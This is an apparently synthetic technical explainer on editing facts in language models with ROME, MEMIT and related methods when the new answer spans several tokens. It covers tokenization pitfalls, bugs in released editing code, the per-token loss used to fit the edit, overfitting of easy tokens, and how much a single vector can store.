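# Editing facts whose answers span several tokens

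## How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. Some of what a model learns is wrong from the start and some goes out of date, but retraining to fix a few facts is expensive and can damage correct knowledge. Locate-and-edit methods look for the layers that recall a fact and change a few weight matrices there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau et al., 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends the approach to thousands of facts at once.

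Both methods treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) gives an example in which the subject is "Lionel Messi", the relation is "plays for" and the object is "FC Barcelona". The edit changes the object from the original answer, "FC Barcelona", to the new answer, "Inter Miami", which most papers call the target. The edit prompt is the sentence opening used to fit the edit, here "Lionel Messi plays for". A triple has a direction, so the converse statement, that Inter Miami's players include Messi, needs a separate edit.

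### Tokens and the probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole words and often pieces of words. In an example Meng and colleagues use for ROME, "Space Needle" becomes "Space", "Need" and "le". Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write text, it picks one of them, often the most probable, adds it to the end, and predicts again from the longer text.

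The probability of a longer answer is therefore a product of conditional probabilities. If p is the prompt and the answer consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, then

P(t₁ … tₙ | p) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

If "Inter Miami" is two tokens, its probability after "Lionel Messi plays for" is the probability of "Inter" multiplied by the probability of "Miami" after "Lionel Messi plays for Inter". An edit that raised these to 0.9 and 0.5 would give the whole answer a probability of 0.45. Even at 0.9 for every token, a four-token answer has a probability of only about 0.66. Answers of several tokens are rare in the tests that made ROME and MEMIT well known. Park and Jo point out that one-token answers dominate the standard benchmarks.

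### Why the edit goes to a middle layer

ROME and MEMIT work on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a vector, the hidden state, for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used in most of the ROME experiments, has 48 layers. Each layer adds two outputs to the vector. One comes from attention, which carries information from earlier tokens, and the other from a small network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token position separately. The MLP's first matrix widens the vector from 1,600 numbers to 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. A nonlinear function acts on the result, and a second matrix brings it back to 1,600. ROME changes this second matrix in a single layer.

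The choice of layer and token comes from an experiment that Meng and colleagues call causal tracing. They took 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be followed by "Seattle". Adding random noise to the subject's tokens cut the average probability of the correct next token from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then ran the model again with the same noise, restored one hidden state from the undisturbed run, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Restoring states in the top layers at the end of the prompt had a strong effect, as expected, because the model reads its prediction from there. Restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the "le" of "Needle", also had a strong effect, with one state at layer 15 recovering 8.7 percentage points. MLP outputs accounted for most of this second effect.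 Restoring them over ten consecutive layers recovered up to 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle MLPs retrieve stored properties of a subject at the end of its name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. Park and Jo repeated the tracing on two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found the same site in the early-to-middle layers. The original experiment measured the probability of a single object token, so it is not direct evidence of how a model produces the second or third token of an answer.

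### ROME's key, value and update

ROME treats the second MLP matrix, W, as an associative memory in which an input vector acts as a key and the output is the value stored under it. One key represents Messi, and its value is what the layer contributes about him.

The key vector k is the input that W receives at the last token of the subject. Because this input varies with the words in front of the name, ROME runs the model on short texts that all end in the subject, each with a different random opening, and takes the average:

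k = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s).

Here s is the subject, xⱼ is the j-th random opening, N is the number of openings, and k(·) is the input to W at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues report 50 openings of 2 to 10 tokens in the main text but 20 in the implementation appendix, half five tokens long and half ten. When they left the openings out, ROME's combined score, the harmonic mean of the three usual tests, fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Words after the subject cannot affect the key, because the model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones. "Lionel Messi plays for" and "Lionel Messi was born in" therefore give W the same key, so the relation has to be encoded in the value.

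The value vector v is the output that W should give for that key. To find v, ROME freezes all the weights and replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a vector, which it adjusts by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer a high probability after the edit prompt. In the Messi example, putting v at "Messi" makes "Inter Miami" likely.

The last step writes the pair into W. ROME looks for the matrix Ŵ that maps k exactly to v and otherwise disturbs the stored associations as little as possible:

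minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk = v,

where the columns of K are the keys already in the memory and the columns of V are their values. On the assumption that W is the best least-squares fit to those old pairs, the solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

v − Wk is the gap between the output required by the edit and the output W gives now. C stands for KKᵀ, which summarises how the stored keys are distributed; the superscript −1 marks an inverse and T a transpose. Nobody has a list of the keys that training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 inputs to W, recorded as the model processed Wikipedia articles. The estimate is right only up to a constant factor, which cancels in the formula. Λ is a column vector and (C⁻¹k)ᵀ is a row vector, so their product is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. When Ŵ is multiplied by k, the added term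 contributes exactly v − Wk, so the output becomes v.

By the same formula, the edit also changes the layer's output for any other key k′, by the gap v − Wk multiplied by the ratio (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k). If another footballer's key gave a ratio of 0.2, the output for him would shift by a fifth of the change intended for Messi. The output for a subject whose ratio is near zero barely changes.

### What MEMIT changes

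An exact constraint on one key suits one fact. To insert many together, MEMIT drops the constraint and minimises the squared error on the old associations plus the squared error on the new ones. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the new values as the columns of V₁, the update is

Ŵ = W + (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

C is now the average of kkᵀ over the sampled inputs, and λ sets how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues used a λ of 15,000 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

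Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective, which is to preserve the outputs for old keys while memorising new pairs. ROME memorises with an equality constraint and MEMIT with a least-squares term. For a single fact, ROME moves the output for k across the whole gap v − Wk. MEMIT moves it by the fraction a/(1 + a) of the gap, where a = kᵀC⁻¹k / λ, so the output never quite reaches the value that the optimisation found. A larger λ protects old knowledge but leaves the output further from the new value. When Meng and colleagues varied λ, higher values preserved answers about unedited subjects better but lowered success on the edited facts.

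The shortfall matters little for single edits on some models. Gupta and colleagues edited 1,000 facts from CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false statements released with ROME, and restricted both methods to one layer. On paraphrased prompts, ROME and MEMIT scored within 0.2 points of each other in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but in Llama-2-7B ROME scored 96.7 and MEMIT 91.7.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in the case of GPT-J. It first optimises the hidden state that the last subject token should have after layer 8, then updates the layers from the lowest up. The update to layer 3 is meant to cover a sixth of the distance to that state, the update to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until the update to layer 8 covers the rest. Because each update alters the inputs of the layers above it, MEMIT recomputes the hidden states every time. The least-squares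 formula can be used without this spreading, and Gupta and colleagues tested MEMIT on a single layer. It handled batches of up to 4,096 facts in GPT-J, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama-2-7B. For larger batches, editing several layers worked better in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2-7B.

Later methods keep much of this procedure. According to Park and Jo, AlphaEdit keeps MEMIT's search for the value but restricts the weight change to directions that do not disturb preserved knowledge. PMET changes the search by optimising an attention term alongside the MLP term, then writes only the MLP term into the weights.

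### The three usual tests

Researchers test an edit with three kinds of prompt. Efficacy is the success rate on the edit prompt, such as "Lionel Messi plays for". Generalization is the success rate on paraphrases, such as "Which club does Lionel Messi play for?", and it reveals edits that work only for one wording. Specificity measures whether the model keeps its original answer for neighbouring subjects, which share the relation and the original answer with the edited subject. For example, after an edit that changes Messi's club from Barcelona, the model should still say that another Barcelona player plays for Barcelona.

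For single CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues reported that ROME reached 100.0% efficacy, 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbours. The unedited model scored only 78.1% on neighbours, so the edit lowered that score by less than three points. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues reported that MEMIT kept an efficacy of 98.9%, with 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on neighbours. ROME, which had to make the edits one after another, dropped to about 50% on all three measures.

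The names of the tests specify which prompts a researcher uses but not how the answers are scored, so two papers can both report an efficacy of 98% and have measured different things. The CounterFact percentages come from comparing the probabilities of the new and the original answer. On zsRE, a set of factual questions, the developers of ROME and MEMIT checked whether the new answer was the model's top prediction. Park and Jo instead scored the text the model generated.

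With "Inter Miami", the choice of rule can determine whether the edit counts as a success. The edit acts only at the last token of "Messi", and the model has to get both words of the answer from there, predicting the second after "Inter" is already in the text. "Milan" is a plausible alternative to "Miami" there, since Inter Milan is also a football club. Under a rule based only on the first token, either answer would count as a success. Someone who wants to correct a model needs to know whether it writes the whole new answer after such an edit.

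## Writing the new answer as tokens

Every edit starts with a typed string, which a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, converts into the sequence that ROME or MEMIT uses to fit the value vector. People read "football", " football" and "Football" as the same answer, but a language model has a different token or series of tokens for each. If the fitted tokens differ from the ones the model would write after the prompt, the edit optimises for the wrong output.

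### The space before the answer

The instructions released with ROME include a sample request with the subject "LeBron James", the prompt "LeBron James plays the sport of" and the new answer "football". The instructions for MEMIT use the same format and add an example for Michael Jordan, with the new answer "baseball". Neither answer starts with a space, but ordinary text has a space after "the sport of", and most tokenizers attach it to the next token.

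GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, turns each space into the character "Ġ" before it divides the text, according to a comment in the code of Captum, a library for explaining model outputs. A word in the middle of a sentence therefore gets a different token from the same word at the start of a text. In GPT-2's vocabulary, "the" is token 1169 and " the", with the space, is token 262. If an editing method fitted "football" without the space, a successful edit would make the model write "plays the sport offootball". The usual token, " football", would become more likely only because it resembles the fitted one.

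ROME's code can add the space itself. The research group zjunlp (2024) maintains EasyEdit, a toolkit of many editing methods, and last updated the code of its online demo in June 2024. The demo's copy of ROME adds a space before the answer, but it first checks whether the whole answer is a single space, when it should check only the first character. A user who types " football" therefore ends up with two spaces.

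Some tokenizers also add a space. *Special tokens and whitespaces*, the documentation of a tokenizer from the company AI21, describes a dummy space at the start of each line. An answer tokenized by itself is treated as a line, so the tokenizer adds a space before it, and an editor who has also typed one gets two. AI21's vocabulary has separate tokens for runs of two and four spaces, so a doubled space may change the first token of the answer. A prompt that ends in a space causes the same problem.

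Adding a space also assumes that the answer continues a sentence. In a chat format, the reply usually begins on a new line or after a marker, where the model would write "German" without a space. An edit fitted to " German" then raises the probability of a token that the model would not normally write first.

A leading space shows where a word begins, but nothing in the token shows where the word ends. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, argued that this convention distorts the word probabilities that researchers calculate from tokens. If an edit is meant to produce the answer " German", the probability of that token also includes texts in which the model adds "ic" and writes "Germanic". Researchers can tell whether the answer ended in the right place only from the next token.

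### Spelling, articles and tokenizers

Accents change the bytes that a tokenizer receives. GPT-2's tokenizer starts from bytes and merges them into larger tokens by fixed rules. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, "Röntgen" takes eight bytes because "ö" takes two, and "Rontgen" takes seven. "Roentgen" also takes eight, but not the same eight as "Röntgen". Unicode also allows "ö" as a plain "o" followed by a separate accent mark, which looks the same but brings the name to nine bytes. Unless the tokenizer first converts one form to the other, somebody who copies the name from a database may fit the edit to a token sequence that the model almost never writes.

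If the new answer takes an article, its first token depends on the prompt. After "Lyon is a city in", the answer has to be "the Netherlands", which begins with " the". After "Lyon is a city in the", it has to be "Netherlands". A model that answers "Which country is Lyon in?" may start with "The". The first token " the" is also weak evidence that the edit worked, because it could begin "the United Kingdom" or "the south of France". The unedited model may already give " the" a high probability, in which case nearly all of the change has to happen at the second token.

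Word fragments raise the same problem. When an edit installs "Needle" in GPT-2, the first token of the new answer is "Need", which is also an ordinary verb. Whole words can be as ambiguous as "Inter" was. For example, "United States", "United Kingdom" and "United Arab Emirates" all begin with "United".

The number of tokens in an answer also depends on the model. Park and Jo counted the tokens in the same 20,877 CounterFact answers using the tokenizers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and LLaDA, a model of similar size that fills in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA's tokenizer split 149 of the answers into three tokens, while Llama's split none into more than two. In KAMEL, a dataset with longer answers, 21,230 of 53,287 answers had four or more tokens under LLaDA's tokenizer and 21,617 under Llama's, so at least 387 answers were in that group under only one of the tokenizers.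 In each dataset, the two tokenizers therefore split at least about 0.7% of the answers differently. The true share may be higher, because differences in opposite directions cancel in the totals, and because two tokenizers can split a name in different places and still produce the same number of tokens.

Even a small difference in tokenization matters when comparing models if it affects the facts under test, because one model may have to learn one token where the other has to learn two. When Park and Jo measured how editing success changes with answer length, they used only facts whose new answers had the same number of tokens in both models being compared.

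### Faults in the released code

Lut-hub (2024), in *Suggestions for PMET Method on Llama*, reported a tokenization fault to the maintainers of EasyEdit. The Llama 2 tokenizer puts a start-of-text token before any text it processes. EasyEdit's version of PMET tokenized the new answer separately and kept that token, so the target became a start token followed by "German". The code added the start token to the end of the edit prompt, "What is the native language of Christiane Cohendy?", and then searched for a value that would make the model write "German" after it. In normal use the start token comes only at the beginning of a text, so this situation would never arise.

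EasyEdit's version of MEMIT has two lines that remove the start token. Lut-hub printed the optimisation logs of both methods for the same fact. At the first step, the average probability of the answer was 0.00002 with PMET and 0.002 with MEMIT, about a hundred times higher. Neither method had changed the model by then, so the difference must come mainly from the text and the target. After three adjustments, the probabilities were 0.0013 with PMET and 0.080 with MEMIT, but this gap is harder to interpret because PMET also searches differently. The logs end there, and Lut-hub did not report whether the finished PMET edit worked. Later in May 2024, a maintainer promised to switch off automatic special tokens throughout the code. The copy of ROME in zjunlp's demo has that setting.

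A different weakness in the demo's copy of ROME affects only answers of several tokens. To fit "Inter Miami", the code needs a text that contains the prompt and every token of the answer except the last. It produces this text in three steps:

1. It tokenizes the answer, for example into " Inter" and " Miami".
2. It turns all the tokens except the last back into characters and joins them to the prompt, which gives "Lionel Messi plays for Inter".
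3. It tokenizes the joined text again and, at the last two positions, fits the model to predict " Inter" after "for" and " Miami" after "Inter".

The procedure works if the second tokenization returns the same tokens as the first, which is not guaranteed. *Agentic RL*, a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, warns that turning tokens into text and tokenizing the text again can produce different tokens. Captum's code handles this mismatch by falling back on a simpler method.

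Spaces are again a likely cause. If the tokenizer drops the leading space when it turns " Inter" back into characters, the text becomes "Lionel Messi plays forInter", and the edit trains the model to produce " Miami" after a string that the model would not write. The number of tokens may also change, for example if the tokenizer divides "forInter" into "for", "In" and "ter". The code finds its positions by counting back from the end, so it would then train the model to predict " Inter" at "In", one position too late. Tests with one-token answers cannot reveal this fault because they leave no answer tokens to convert back in the second step.

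Whether a leading space is kept depends on the tokenizer and the software version. Hugging Face's transformers library supplies the tokenizers for most editing code. Its update *fix the way we convert tokens to strings* made the Llama tokenizer keep leading spaces, and the developers marked the change as potentially breaking for existing programs. The same editing script could therefore fit different text before and after the update.

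Padding can also cause ROME to miscalculate the answer's position. ROME fits the new answer after several random openings at once, and because these texts differ in length, the tokenizer adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. The demo's copy of ROME assumes that the padding comes at the end. If it came at the beginning, the positions calculated for the answer would fall too early in the shorter texts. This may have happened in practice. In *Got bad results using MEMIT to edit Qwen model*, a report about a 14-billion-parameter model, the maintainers of EasyEdit suggested setting the padding to the right. They had not tried to edit that model themselves, so their diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed.

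In November 2024, EasyEdit's maintainers announced that they had fixed computational bugs in the toolkit's versions of ROME and MEMIT. They also updated the affected table of results in the toolkit's paper, and the scores improved. The announcement does not link the bugs to tokenization. Wrong target tokens would also damage AlphaEdit's edits, because AlphaEdit searches for the value in the same way as MEMIT.

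### Answers with more than one name

Even with the right tokens, an edit installs one string where a reader would accept several. Someone who asks for a person's country of citizenship will be content with "United States", "USA" or "America". For that reader, the probability of a correct answer is a sum over the accepted names:

P(correct) = P("United States") + P("USA") + P("America") + …

A name that extends another, such as "United States of America", should not be counted separately in the sum, because the shorter name's probability already includes it. The optimisation raises only the term for the string in the edit request. Suppose an edited model writes "United States" 70% of the time and "USA" 15% of the time. It names the right country in 85% of its answers, but a test that accepts only "United States" scores the edit at 70%.

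The choice of name also determines which tokens the model has to learn to produce. "USA" and "United States" begin with different tokens and may differ in length, and each suits some sentences better than others. For example, "the United States" follows "a citizen of" more naturally than "United States" does. If the installed form fits the edit prompt but reads badly after a paraphrase of it, the model may produce other wording there, which could express either the new fact or the old one.

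*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) describes two benchmarks, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, that list aliases of the new answer and accept any of them in the generated text when scoring an edit. When Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand, this matching rejected relatively few correct answers, provided the model had generated at least ten tokens. The aliases help only with scoring, because the edit still fits the model to one string.

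No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have isolated how much the form of the new answer affects an edit. To do so, researchers would have to install the same fact in fresh copies of a model, once as "USA" and once as "United States", and count either name as correct in each copy. Park and Jo varied the number of tokens but used different facts at each length. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) dealt with different names for the subject, not the answer. It trains a small module to bring the keys for those names together and adds a gate that keeps the edit from affecting unrelated subjects. This remedy does not carry over to aliases of the answer, because they do not affect the key. The same country can also take one token in English and several in another language, but no experiment seems to have separated the effect of the extra tokens from that of the model's weaker knowledge of the language.

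### Checking the string before an edit

Most of these faults show up when the tokens are printed, which takes a few lines of code.

- Ask the unedited model about other subjects that really have the new answer, and copy the form it uses, including the article, capitals and accents.
- Tokenize the prompt and the answer together, in the format in which people will use the model. Make sure the prompt's own tokens have not changed, and compare the rest with the target in the editing code.
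- Look for a doubled or missing space where the prompt meets the answer, and for a start token anywhere after the beginning.
- If the answer has several tokens, print the text that the code builds for fitting. It should end with all of the answer's tokens except the last.
- Check which side the padding is on, and record the version of the tokenizer library.
- If the first token could begin many other answers, as " the" and " United" can, do not count it as a sign of success.
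- Write down the acceptable aliases before running the edit, so that the results do not influence the list.

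## Fitting one vector to every token of the answer

Once the new answer has the right tokens, ROME searches for the value vector. Meng and colleagues define it as the vector z that minimises

L(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z(answer | xⱼ + p) + D_KL(P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′)).

P gives the unedited model's probabilities, and P_z gives the probabilities when z replaces the edited layer's MLP output at the last subject token. The edit prompt is p, and the xⱼ are N random openings, as in the formula for the key. The short neutral phrase "{subject} is a" is p′.

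The first term averages the negative log-probability of the new answer over the openings. With natural logarithms, this loss is 0 when the model gives the answer a probability of 100%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. Averaging over the openings makes the fitted vector more likely to work in the middle of a longer text too.

The second term protects what the model knows about the subject apart from the edited relation. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the edited and the unedited predictions,

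D_KL(P_z ‖ P) = Σₓ P_z(x | p′) log [P_z(x | p′) / P(x | p′)],

where x runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions agree, and it would be large if z made the model continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "city". Meng and colleagues call this kind of damage essence drift, and the KL term does not prevent all of it. After ROME changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used it for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

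### One loss for each token

The equation treats the answer as a unit, but the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. For an answer of n tokens, the loss after one opening is

−log P_z(t₁ | xⱼ + p) − log P_z(t₂ | xⱼ + p, t₁) − … − log P_z(tₙ | xⱼ + p, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

For "Inter Miami", one part of the loss measures how well the model predicts "Inter" after "Lionel Messi plays for", and the other how well it predicts "Miami" after "Lionel Messi plays for Inter". ROME and MEMIT therefore fit the whole answer, contrary to a common claim that they fit only its first token.

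Each term in the sum is conditioned on the earlier answer tokens, a procedure known as teacher forcing. Early in the search, the model may still give "Barcelona" the highest probability after "plays for", but the loss on "Miami" is computed with "Inter" already in place. This takes little compute, because a transformer predicts a next token at every position and one pass over the text yields all n losses. However, the search raises the probability of "Miami" in a context that the model will reach by itself only if it generates "Inter" first. The sum ends with the last answer token, so the objective does not constrain what the model writes after that.

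### How a vector at the subject reaches later tokens

The edit acts at the last token of the subject, which may be many tokens before the end of the answer. It can still affect every answer token, because each one comes after the subject and has access to the edited state through attention.

1. The edited layer adds v to the hidden state at "Messi".
2. In the layers above, attention at "for" reads that state, and the model predicts "Inter".
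3. With "Inter" now in the text, attention at the new position reads the same state at "Messi", and the model predicts "Miami".

Information from the state at "Messi" can also reach "Inter" indirectly, through the states at "plays" and "for". In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues edit layer 18 of 48, which leaves about 30 layers for all of this to happen. During fitting, the gradient of the loss on "Miami" flows back along the same routes to adjust v.

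The state at "Messi" stays the same as the answer grows, so one vector has to support every prediction in the answer, although each prediction uses it from a different position. At "Inter", the model might rely more on the word itself, which favours "Milan", than on anything stored at "Messi".

In ROME's objective, the losses on all the answer's tokens affect the same vector. Some methods for longer answers give up this connection between tokens. *μKE* (2025) criticises AnyEdit, which fits an answer one stretch at a time, for fitting the state for each stretch without using the tokens in later stretches.

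### Averaging, stopping and the limit on the change

EasyEdit's copy of ROME implements the search in the file *compute v*. This implementation differs from the published equation in several ways, some of which depend on the length of the answer.

The published equation adds up the token losses, whereas the code divides their sum by n:

loss = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ −log P(tᵢ | xⱼ + p, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) + KL term + weight decay.

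Weight decay is a penalty that grows with the size of the change to the vector. Dividing by n keeps the answer term from outweighing the two penalties when the answer is long, but it also reduces the weight of each token. If only the first token is hard to change, it has the full weight of the answer term in a one-token answer but a quarter of it in a four-token answer, while the weights of the penalties stay the same.

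The averaging also affects the average probability that the program prints for the answer, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If "Inter" has a probability of 0.9 and "Miami" has 0.5, the program prints 0.67, although the model would write both words only 45% of the time.

The search stops when the total loss, including penalties, falls below 0.05, or after a fixed number of passes, at most 20 according to the appendix on ROME. The last pass measures the loss without adjusting the vector, so 20 passes allow 19 adjustments. The code then writes the vector into the weights without checking that the new answer has become likely.

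Neither limit depends on the length of the answer. A mean token loss of 0.05 gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.95, a four-token answer 0.82, and a ten-token answer 0.61. If the code summed the losses, as the equation does, every answer would need a probability of at least 0.95.

A third limit applies to the size of the change. The code searches for a change δ rather than for z itself. It starts δ at zero and adds it to the layer's output at the last subject token in every text. Whenever δ grows longer than a set multiple of the original output's length, the code scales it back to that limit. The published equation has no such limit.

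The KL term differs as well. In the usual configuration, the code compares the predictions immediately after the subject, where the next word in p′ is "is", but not those after "is a". The term's weight is also unclear. Meng and colleagues give a factor of 100 in the ROME appendix, although the printed equation has no factor, and the MEMIT paper lists 0.0625 for ROME on GPT-J.

MEMIT's objective has the same answer term:

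δ = argmin (1/N) Σⱼ −log P(answer | xⱼ + p), with h + δ in place of h.

Here h is the full hidden state of the last subject token after the highest edited layer, whereas ROME replaces only the MLP's contribution to that state. The loss that Meng and colleagues give for MEMIT has no KL term, but EasyEdit's version does. In one EasyEdit log, the loss after the first adjustment was 4.399 for the answer, 0.099 for the KL term and 0.033 for weight decay.

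For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues ran 25 steps and kept δ shorter than three quarters of the length of h. For GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, they ran 20 steps and lowered the limit to three tenths. Each layer normalises the hidden state before using it, so the state's direction matters more than its length. A δ three quarters as long as h can turn the state by at most 49 degrees, and one three tenths as long can turn it by at most 17. Running more steps cannot produce a new answer that needs a larger turn.

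The final loss of the search is measured with the fitted state in place, but MEMIT's weight update only approximates that state. Any shortfall affects all the answer tokens at once, and the token with the smallest margin over the alternatives is likely to fail first. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (ICML 2026) reports that editing methods still commonly compute one target state and spread it over earlier layers. It proposes working forward through the layers instead.

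### Two fits with the same average

The mean loss may not show which token has the smallest lead. For example, the search for a three-token answer could end with a mean loss of 0.4 whether the loss is spread evenly or unevenly across the tokens.

| Fit | Token losses | Mean loss | Token probabilities | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.30 |
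| Uneven | 1.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.33, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.30 |

If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, it writes the whole answer 30% of the time with either fit. Most editing tests instead have the model pick the most probable token at each position. With the even fit, it always writes the new answer, because no other token can have a probability above 0.33. With the uneven fit, other tokens have two thirds of the probability at the first position. If the first token of the original answer has 0.5, the model writes that token, and the well-fitted second and third tokens don't help.

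A token is certain to be the most probable one when its probability is above one half, which corresponds to a loss below 0.69. Above that loss, whether it is the most probable depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens, which the objective does not measure.

The search raises the difficult token's score more strongly than the others. The gradient of −log p with respect to a token's raw score has size 1 − p, which is 0.67 for the first token of the uneven fit and 0.05 for each of the others. The gradient is therefore nearly 14 times as large for the first token, and the gap should close with enough steps. A mean loss of 0.4 is eight times the stopping threshold, so the search in this example either ran out of steps or reached the limit on δ.

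A search that reaches the threshold leaves much less room for this. With three tokens and a mean loss below 0.05, no token can have an average loss above 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86. An answer would need at least 14 tokens for one of them to have a probability below one half. These figures apply only to the edit prompt with the fitted vector in place. A paraphrase or an incomplete weight update may raise the losses again.

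### Which tokens are hard to fit

The first token usually has the highest loss before the edit. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, examined the loss on each token in Llama 2 before editing and found that it was high only for some tokens, such as the first, and already low for many others. They explain that if the new answer is a US president's name, such as "Donald Trump" or "Joe Biden", the model can be expected to complete it when given "Donald" or "Joe".

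Suppose an unedited model gives "Inter" a probability of 0.001 after "Lionel Messi plays for", and gives "Miami" a probability of 0.6 after "Inter". The losses are 6.9 and 0.5, so the first token accounts for 93% of the total. Such an edit is not much harder than one with a one-token answer, because the model already assigns a high probability to "Miami" once "Inter" is in place.

This help disappears when the model has not learned the name. The tokenizer may split a rare surname into four fragments, none of which helps the model predict the next. If each had a probability of 0.01, the four losses would total 18.4, and the vector would have to supply nearly all of that information. This is most likely with invented or recent names, which editors have good reason to add.

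A later token can also be the hard one when the new answer shares its first token with the original. To change a person's citizenship from "United States" to "United Kingdom", the edit has to do almost nothing at "United". At the next position, it has to overcome both the model's strong tendency to write "States" after "United" and its stored association between this person and American citizenship. Because the loss on "United" is close to zero, including it halves the average loss and makes the fit look better than it is. If "Kingdom" still had a loss of 1.1, or a probability of 0.33, the mean loss would be about 0.55 and the program would print an average probability of 0.58.

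### Overfitting the easy tokens

Liu and colleagues focus mainly on the opposite error, which they call heterogeneous token overfitting. Standard training keeps raising the probability of every answer token, so tokens that were likely from the start become excessively likely while the hard ones catch up. To detect this, they took the log-probability that the unedited model gave to the tokens it would have generated itself, and subtracted the log-probability of the new answer's tokens during the edit. A negative difference means that the model now gives the new token a higher probability than the unedited model gave its own choice. When half of the tokens had negative differences, the values varied widely from token to token.

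They link overfitting to a loss of portability, the model's ability to reason with the new fact. For example, a model that has learned of a new US president should also name the right first lady. When they edited Llama 2 with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights, the loss on reworded questions kept falling. The loss on questions that required reasoning fell at first, then rose and ended higher than before the edit.

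The proposed remedy, OVERTONE, adjusts the training target for each token separately. It mixes the correct token with the model's own current predictions, as long as the correct token remains the most probable, and stops training on a token once the model is close enough to this target. On zsRE questions with Llama 2, OVERTONE raised LoRA's portability score from 23.3 to 61.2. Success on the edit prompt stayed at 100, but success on rewordings fell from 100 to 94.3. Without stopping separately for each token, portability reached only 26.6, so the mixed target alone accounts for little of the improvement.

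Liu and colleagues applied OVERTONE to LoRA, to FT-M, which fine-tunes one layer, and to MELO and WISE, which store new facts in extra parameters. They tested ROME and MEMIT only as baselines, without OVERTONE, so the study does not show how much ROME's vector overfits. The baseline scores do not settle this either. On zsRE, ROME's portability with Llama 2 was 55.7, far above that of LoRA without OVERTONE, but on a set of counterfactual statements from WikiData, ROME scored 56.9 and LoRA without OVERTONE scored 71.9.

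The measurements on the unedited model carry over to ROME, because it starts from the same token probabilities and minimises the same kind of loss. ROME also has safeguards that ordinary fine-tuning lacks, including the early stop and the limit on δ. But its stop depends on the total loss, so while "Inter" is still unlikely, the search keeps raising the probability of "Miami" as well. Some of the change that the limit on δ allows may therefore go to a token that would have been the most likely anyway. OVERTONE's separate stop for each token could easily be added to the search for v, but Liu and colleagues did not try this.

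### Whether one vector can hold a long answer

If edits with long answers fail, an obvious explanation is that a single vector has no room for so many tokens. Simple arithmetic makes this doubtful. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can store at most d × b bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of size V takes at most log₂ V bits. The number of tokens therefore cannot exceed

d × b / log₂ V.

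*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, for which the limit is about 1,931 tokens. The value vector in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers and the model's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the same formula gives a limit of about 1,640.

A bound of this kind does not guarantee that a model can recover that much from one vector, so Kuratov and colleagues tested it. They froze a language model, placed a separate trainable vector in front of each text, and adjusted the vector until the model predicted the text from it. A length counted as a success if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly under teacher forcing. Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,568 tokens on text from books and the same on recent fan fiction, which could not have been in its training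 data. It reached 792 on random words, where knowledge of language helps little. The smallest transformer, Pythia-160M, reached 80 tokens on book text and 65 on random words.

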